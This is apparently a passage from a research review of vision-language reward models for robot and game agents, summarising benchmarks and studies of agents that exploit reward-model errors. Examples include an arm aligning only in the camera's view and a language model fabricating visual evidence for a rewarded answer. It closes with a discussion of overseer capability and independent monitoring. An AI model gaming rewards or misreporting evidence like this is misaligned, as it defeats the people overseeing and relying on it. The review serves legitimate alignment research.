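GPT-5 mini helped write the benchmark's altered instructions and filter its labels, and the human checkers saw its reasoning, so its second place may overstate its ability. Outside RoboArena, the test failures were made the same way as the training failures. Training cut Qwen3-VL 8B's error by 0.227 overall but by only 0.079 on RoboArena, which suggests that part of the gain is specific to artificial failures. The general-purpose models in the test date from 2025, before GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which were very good at ordering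 short actions.

The artificial failures were still essential. Trained without them, the smaller RoboReward model had an overall error of 1.450, compared with 1.032 for the same VLM before any training on robot data. Its training data probably contained so many successes that it learned to give high scores too often.

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm, starting from a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. They measured success over 20 trials:

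| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the agent had to learn from the reward. It also fits the researchers' simulations, where more accurate reward models produced better agents (a correlation of 0.83). Neither task was in the arm's training, so RoboReward is still zero-shot in the sense that a new task needs only a new instruction, but someone first had to collect and score the robot data. RoboReward's score also arrives only at the end of an episode, whereas CLIP gives the agent feedback at every step. Lee and colleagues claim good results only for short tasks.

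### Which part of the training matters?

Several groups kept CLIP-style scores but fine-tuned the models that produce them on videos of people or robots performing tasks, using increasingly complicated training objectives. It was hard to tell whether the objectives helped, because each group also used different data and a different underlying model.

Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, held those other factors fixed. They fine-tuned SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, on the same 132 expert episodes from Meta-World with six different objectives. The simplest was a triplet loss, which takes an instruction, an earlier picture and a later picture from the same successful episode, and penalises the model by

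max( 0, S(earlier) − S(later) + m )

where S is the picture's similarity to the instruction and m is a margin. The penalty disappears once the later picture scores higher by at least m. As with Bradley–Terry, only the difference between the two scores matters, but here the passage of time supplies the preference and no VLM or person has to.

Roy and colleagues tested the models on three tasks left out of training: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door. The models had to pick which of two moments from random or imperfect episodes had the higher ground-truth reward. The triplet loss gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for the next best objective and 52.1% for the worst. A second test measured whether scores rose steadily during expert episodes. The triplet loss was again slightly ahead on average, but its lead was much smaller than the spread in the results. Every objective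 did badly on the door task in this second test.

They conclude that much of the reported progress could come from data and architecture rather than cleverer objectives. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because they did not vary the data or the architecture to measure each one's contribution. They also did not train any agents, and a 2.5-percentage-point lead in choosing between moments may not affect what an agent learns.

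The untuned SigLIP2, which is more informative about VLM-RM, was right 46.9% of the time. This is slightly worse than guessing, so its score was useless on these tasks until the model had been trained on some robot data. However, Roy and colleagues used only the base size of SigLIP2, and a larger one might have done better. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a CLIP-style model labels most of the comparisons and a more reliable but costly source, such as a person, labels a selected few. The method also uses those few labels to fine-tune the CLIP-style model as the agent trains.

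## Do agents exploit the mistakes of vision-language reward models?

Later experiments show that agents do exploit these mistakes, although the original VLM-RM experiments gave little sign of it. Rocamonde and colleagues expected more capable VLMs to fix the failures they had seen, but they thought rewards could still be misspecified because a prompt may leave out some of what the user wants, or because a VLM may generalise poorly from the prompt to the images. They expected the risk to grow with complex tasks, which are hard to describe in one prompt, and suggested that a VLM could clarify the details in a dialogue with the user. They also called it "crucial" to monitor trained agents independently.

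*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a benchmark that followed *RoboReward*, reports that a VLM can give the same robot episode different rewards when the instruction is paraphrased.

### Little hacking in the original experiments

The VLM-RM paper left to future work how well the reward holds up under optimisation pressure, when training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest. When the team announced the paper, they said they were somewhat surprised to find little evidence of reward hacking. In preliminary experiments, smaller CLIP models had led to behaviour that looked like hacking, but this went away with larger models. The team didn't describe the behaviour, so it is hard to tell how serious it was.

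The observation fits the kneeling results, where only the largest CLIP model succeeded. But recognising reward hacking requires knowing both the reward the agent earned and how well it did the task, and a success rate measures only the second. If CLIP couldn't tell crossed arms from plain standing, the robot that failed to cross its arms could have earned nearly the maximum reward by just standing there. That would arguably be reward hacking, even though it looks like an ordinary failure to learn.

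### False positives from cosine similarity

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found clearer problems in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notoriously hard for AI agents; Minigrid, a grid world with long instruction sequences; and Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The games rarely gave rewards, so a VLM supplied extra ones for following written instructions. One reward model, Pixl2R, scored the current frame, and another, ELLM-, scored changes over the agent's recent behaviour.

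Both used cosine similarity, like VLM-RM, but with models fine-tuned on expert play. The results are therefore not a direct test of VLM-RM, though fine-tuning should improve the rewards.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why cosine similarity produces false positive rewards. First, instructions that share most of their words get similar embeddings, even if they differ in the one word that matters, such as the colour of the object to pick up. Second, the similarity score is not very sensitive to whether a sequence is complete or in the right order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then repair a machine may score well for only picking up the tool.

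To test this, the researchers took recordings that matched their instructions, then broke the match by reversing the recording, negating the instruction, swapping two steps or cutting one off. The reward models still gave these mismatched pairs high scores.

These errors affected training. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to grab a key and leave the room, but it received rewards across large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. Agents tended to repeat easy actions that earned a reward, such as moving in a particular direction, instead of learning harder ones that needed good timing.

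The table shows the game scores with Pixl2R. DEIR rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, regardless of the instructions. BiMI is the remedy Huang and colleagues propose.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| VLM and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
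| VLM with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

On average, agents scored 49% lower with Pixl2R and 41% lower with ELLM- than with DEIR. In all three games, they also did worse than agents with no extra reward. In Minigrid, adding Pixl2R's VLM reward to DEIR cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3.

BiMI, short for "binary mutual information", makes the VLM's rewards rarer. It pays out only once per instruction, when the similarity passes a threshold set using examples of success. It also pays less for an instruction that the VLM reports as fulfilled too often:

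R = max( 1[similarity ≥ threshold] − f, 0 )

The first term is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and f is the fraction of recent steps at which it passed. If the similarity for "climb the ladder" passed at 5% of recent steps, a step that passes earns a reward of 0.95, compared with 0.30 if it passed at 70%.

BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid, raised it a little in Montezuma's Revenge and lowered it in Crafter. Huang and colleagues emphasise how well BiMI works with DEIR, but it is more useful to compare the combination with DEIR alone. Adding the VLM with BiMI to DEIR raised the score by about half in Montezuma's Revenge, made little difference in Minigrid and nearly halved it in Crafter.

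Huang and colleagues also argue that false positives do more damage than false negatives (failures to reward success). In one test, they either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added small false rewards to the same percentage of the map, and the false rewards hurt more. But a map has many more locations than correct rewards, so they added more false rewards than they removed correct ones. They also show mathematically that false positives raise an upper bound on how far the agent falls short of the best policy, but this doesn't prove that false positives always make the agent worse. They acknowledge that the rarity of rewards in the games they tested may exaggerate the effect.

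### Looking right to the camera

A 2025 Stanford student project found a simpler kind of exploitation. The task was to move a simulated robot arm's gripper to a red target. Gemma 3, an open-weight VLM with 27 billion parameters, supplied the reward based on pictures of the scene.

Before training any agents, the students checked how well the rewards tracked the gripper's distance from the target. The correlation between reward and closeness was 0.6 when the gripper and target were separated only parallel to the image plane, but −0.2 when they were separated only in depth. The VLM's rewards were therefore no help in moving the gripper to the target's depth.

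Over 80% of the trained arm's final positions were in a narrow corridor along the line from the camera through the target. In the picture, the gripper appeared to be at the target, but it was often too near the camera or too far away, and the arm reached the target in only 7% of episodes. The students then trained with two camera views, the front view in half of the simulations and a side view in the other half, and success rose to 41%.

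This is a small study of one environment, and the write-up is inconsistent. The success rate is 7% in the results but 0% in the discussion. The study also says it tested the largest available CLIP model, but the model it lists, ViT-H-14, is one size smaller than the one VLM-RM used to train its humanoid to kneel. Using the smaller model doesn't affect the robot-arm result, which used only Gemma 3, but it weakens the study's comparison of CLIP with newer VLMs.

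Gemma 3 rewarded the arm for lining up with the target in the image but gave it almost no extra reward for getting the depth right, so the arm learned only to line up. It also didn't need to discover a clever trick to do this.

People can make the same mistake. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, shows a robot trained on human judgements to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

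In both cases the solution was to provide more information about depth. A more capable judge might have made better use of the original pictures, but it couldn't have recovered information they didn't contain.

Human raters who keep giving feedback during training can respond to what the agent has learned. VLM-RM lacks this correction because its CLIP model is fixed, so an agent that discovers an error in the reward can exploit it for the rest of the run.

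### Do more capable VLMs prevent it?

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tracked both the VLM's reward and true success while training a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight VLM with 8 billion parameters, looked at video frames and answered 1 for success or 0 for failure. Over five training runs, the VLM's reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

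The researchers designed this experiment to make the problem easy to see. They queried the VLM at every step, which gave the agent many chances to collect false rewards. In their main experiments, they queried it only at the end of each episode, but agents trained with the VLM's rewards still did much worse than those trained with the true reward.

The VLM's error rates on the nut task show how misleading accuracy can be. On clips from three successful demonstrations, the VLM reported success in 5.3% of the clips where the task was unfinished and 0.6% of the clips where it was finished. It therefore rewarded unfinished work more often than finished work, yet it would look about 95% accurate on a test made up mostly of unfinished clips.

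Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, improves the instruction before training the agent. A second VLM sees examples of the first one's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which the method keeps if it works better on the demonstrations. The measure of "better" is

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

so avoiding false positives matters far more than recognising every success. On a task of placing a can in a container, this cut the false positive rate from 26.1% to zero, but the VLM then recognised only 68.8% of successes instead of all of them. Agents trained with the new instructions generally did better. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, they did about as well as agents trained with a hand-written test of success.

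Demo2Reward needs between three and ten labelled demonstrations, so a single sentence is no longer enough. The new instructions can also fit the demonstrations better than they fit the task. For example, one instruction for closing a box required the box to be lifted off the table. Agents trained with alternative instructions reached similar success rates in these tests, but an irrelevant condition like this could cause problems in a different scene.

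A larger VLM didn't solve the problem. On two tasks, replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with a version four times larger either didn't substantially improve the agents or made them worse. In VLM-RM, by contrast, the largest CLIP model did best.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *SOLE-R1*, using 40 robot tasks, most of them simulated. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 against their own model, also called SOLE-R1, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason about robot videos and estimate progress. The agents started with random behaviour and had no demonstrations or true rewards. Those trained with SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

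To find out why agents failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared each model's progress estimates with the agent's true success. High estimates with low success indicated reward hacking. If both were low, the reward was probably too weak or noisy to learn from. Agents trained with GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mainly through reward hacking, while failures with SOLE-R1 more often came from a weak signal.

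The researchers also watched 100 recordings and classified the main error in each failure. Detecting success that hadn't happened accounted for 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but only 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief event such as the gripper making contact. Lee and colleagues had seen a similar false positive from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave a perfect score to a robot that was meant to put a toy on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

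Schroeder and colleagues' measure of reward hacking used the highest progress estimate from each episode, so one stray high value could make a model with erratic scores seem to have been exploited. The recordings make it unlikely that this explains the whole difference, but 100 recordings split between several models is a small sample.

Retraining SOLE-R1 without parts of its data gives better evidence about the cause. Reward hacking increased substantially when the researchers left out realistic failures and kept only expert videos, some of which were partly reversed. It also increased when they removed general training in spatial reasoning and comparing images. Removing the written reasoning mainly weakened the reward signal.

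These results suggest that training a model to recognise failure matters, as well as its general ability. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may be harder to exploit. SOLE-R1's developers warn that agents can still exploit its errors in unfamiliar situations. They also warn that physical robots need external safeguards and monitoring, much as Rocamonde and colleagues advised in 2023.

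### What this means for AI alignment

The VLM-RM team presented their method as a toy model of schemes in which one pretrained model oversees another, not as a sufficient way to align powerful AI systems. They hoped it would help researchers study how reward hacking depends on the overseer's size and the strength of the agent's training.

The later experiments give some reason to doubt that a more capable overseer is enough to stop agents from exploiting its mistakes. Greater ability clearly helps with some tasks. In the Stanford project, an agent trained with rewards from Gemma 3 completed a simple taxi game 93% of the time, while one trained with CLIP never did. But the agent may become more capable too, and in Pan and colleagues' highway experiment, the agents that learned to exploit the reward were those with larger neural networks. The outcome depends on whether the overseer's errors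 become harder to find faster than agents get better at finding them, and none of these studies varied the abilities of both enough to tell.

High average accuracy isn't enough, especially when success is rare. In a hypothetical example, an untrained agent succeeds in one episode out of 10,000, and a VLM recognises every success but wrongly rewards one failure in 1,000. The VLM is 99.9% accurate, yet about ten out of every eleven rewards would go to failures, and training would make those failures more common. A reward model therefore needs testing on the behaviour that agents learn from it, as well as on a fixed set of videos.

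The robot-arm results also suggest that "independent monitoring" should use information that the reward model lacks. A side view or a direct measurement of the gripper's position would be more useful than a second VLM using the same camera, which could easily make the same mistake about depth.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to language models. Most of the agents here were small networks controlling simulated robots or playing games, with no knowledge of how the reward model worked. A language model starts training with much broader knowledge, which might help it find an evaluator's weaknesses. But a program can check the answers to many language-model tasks, such as mathematics problems, without another model's judgement.

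But checking the answer doesn't rule out reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models with 2 to 32 billion parameters that take in images and text. In one example, a model earned a high reward for correctly answering a question about a chart, but made up the visual evidence for its answer.
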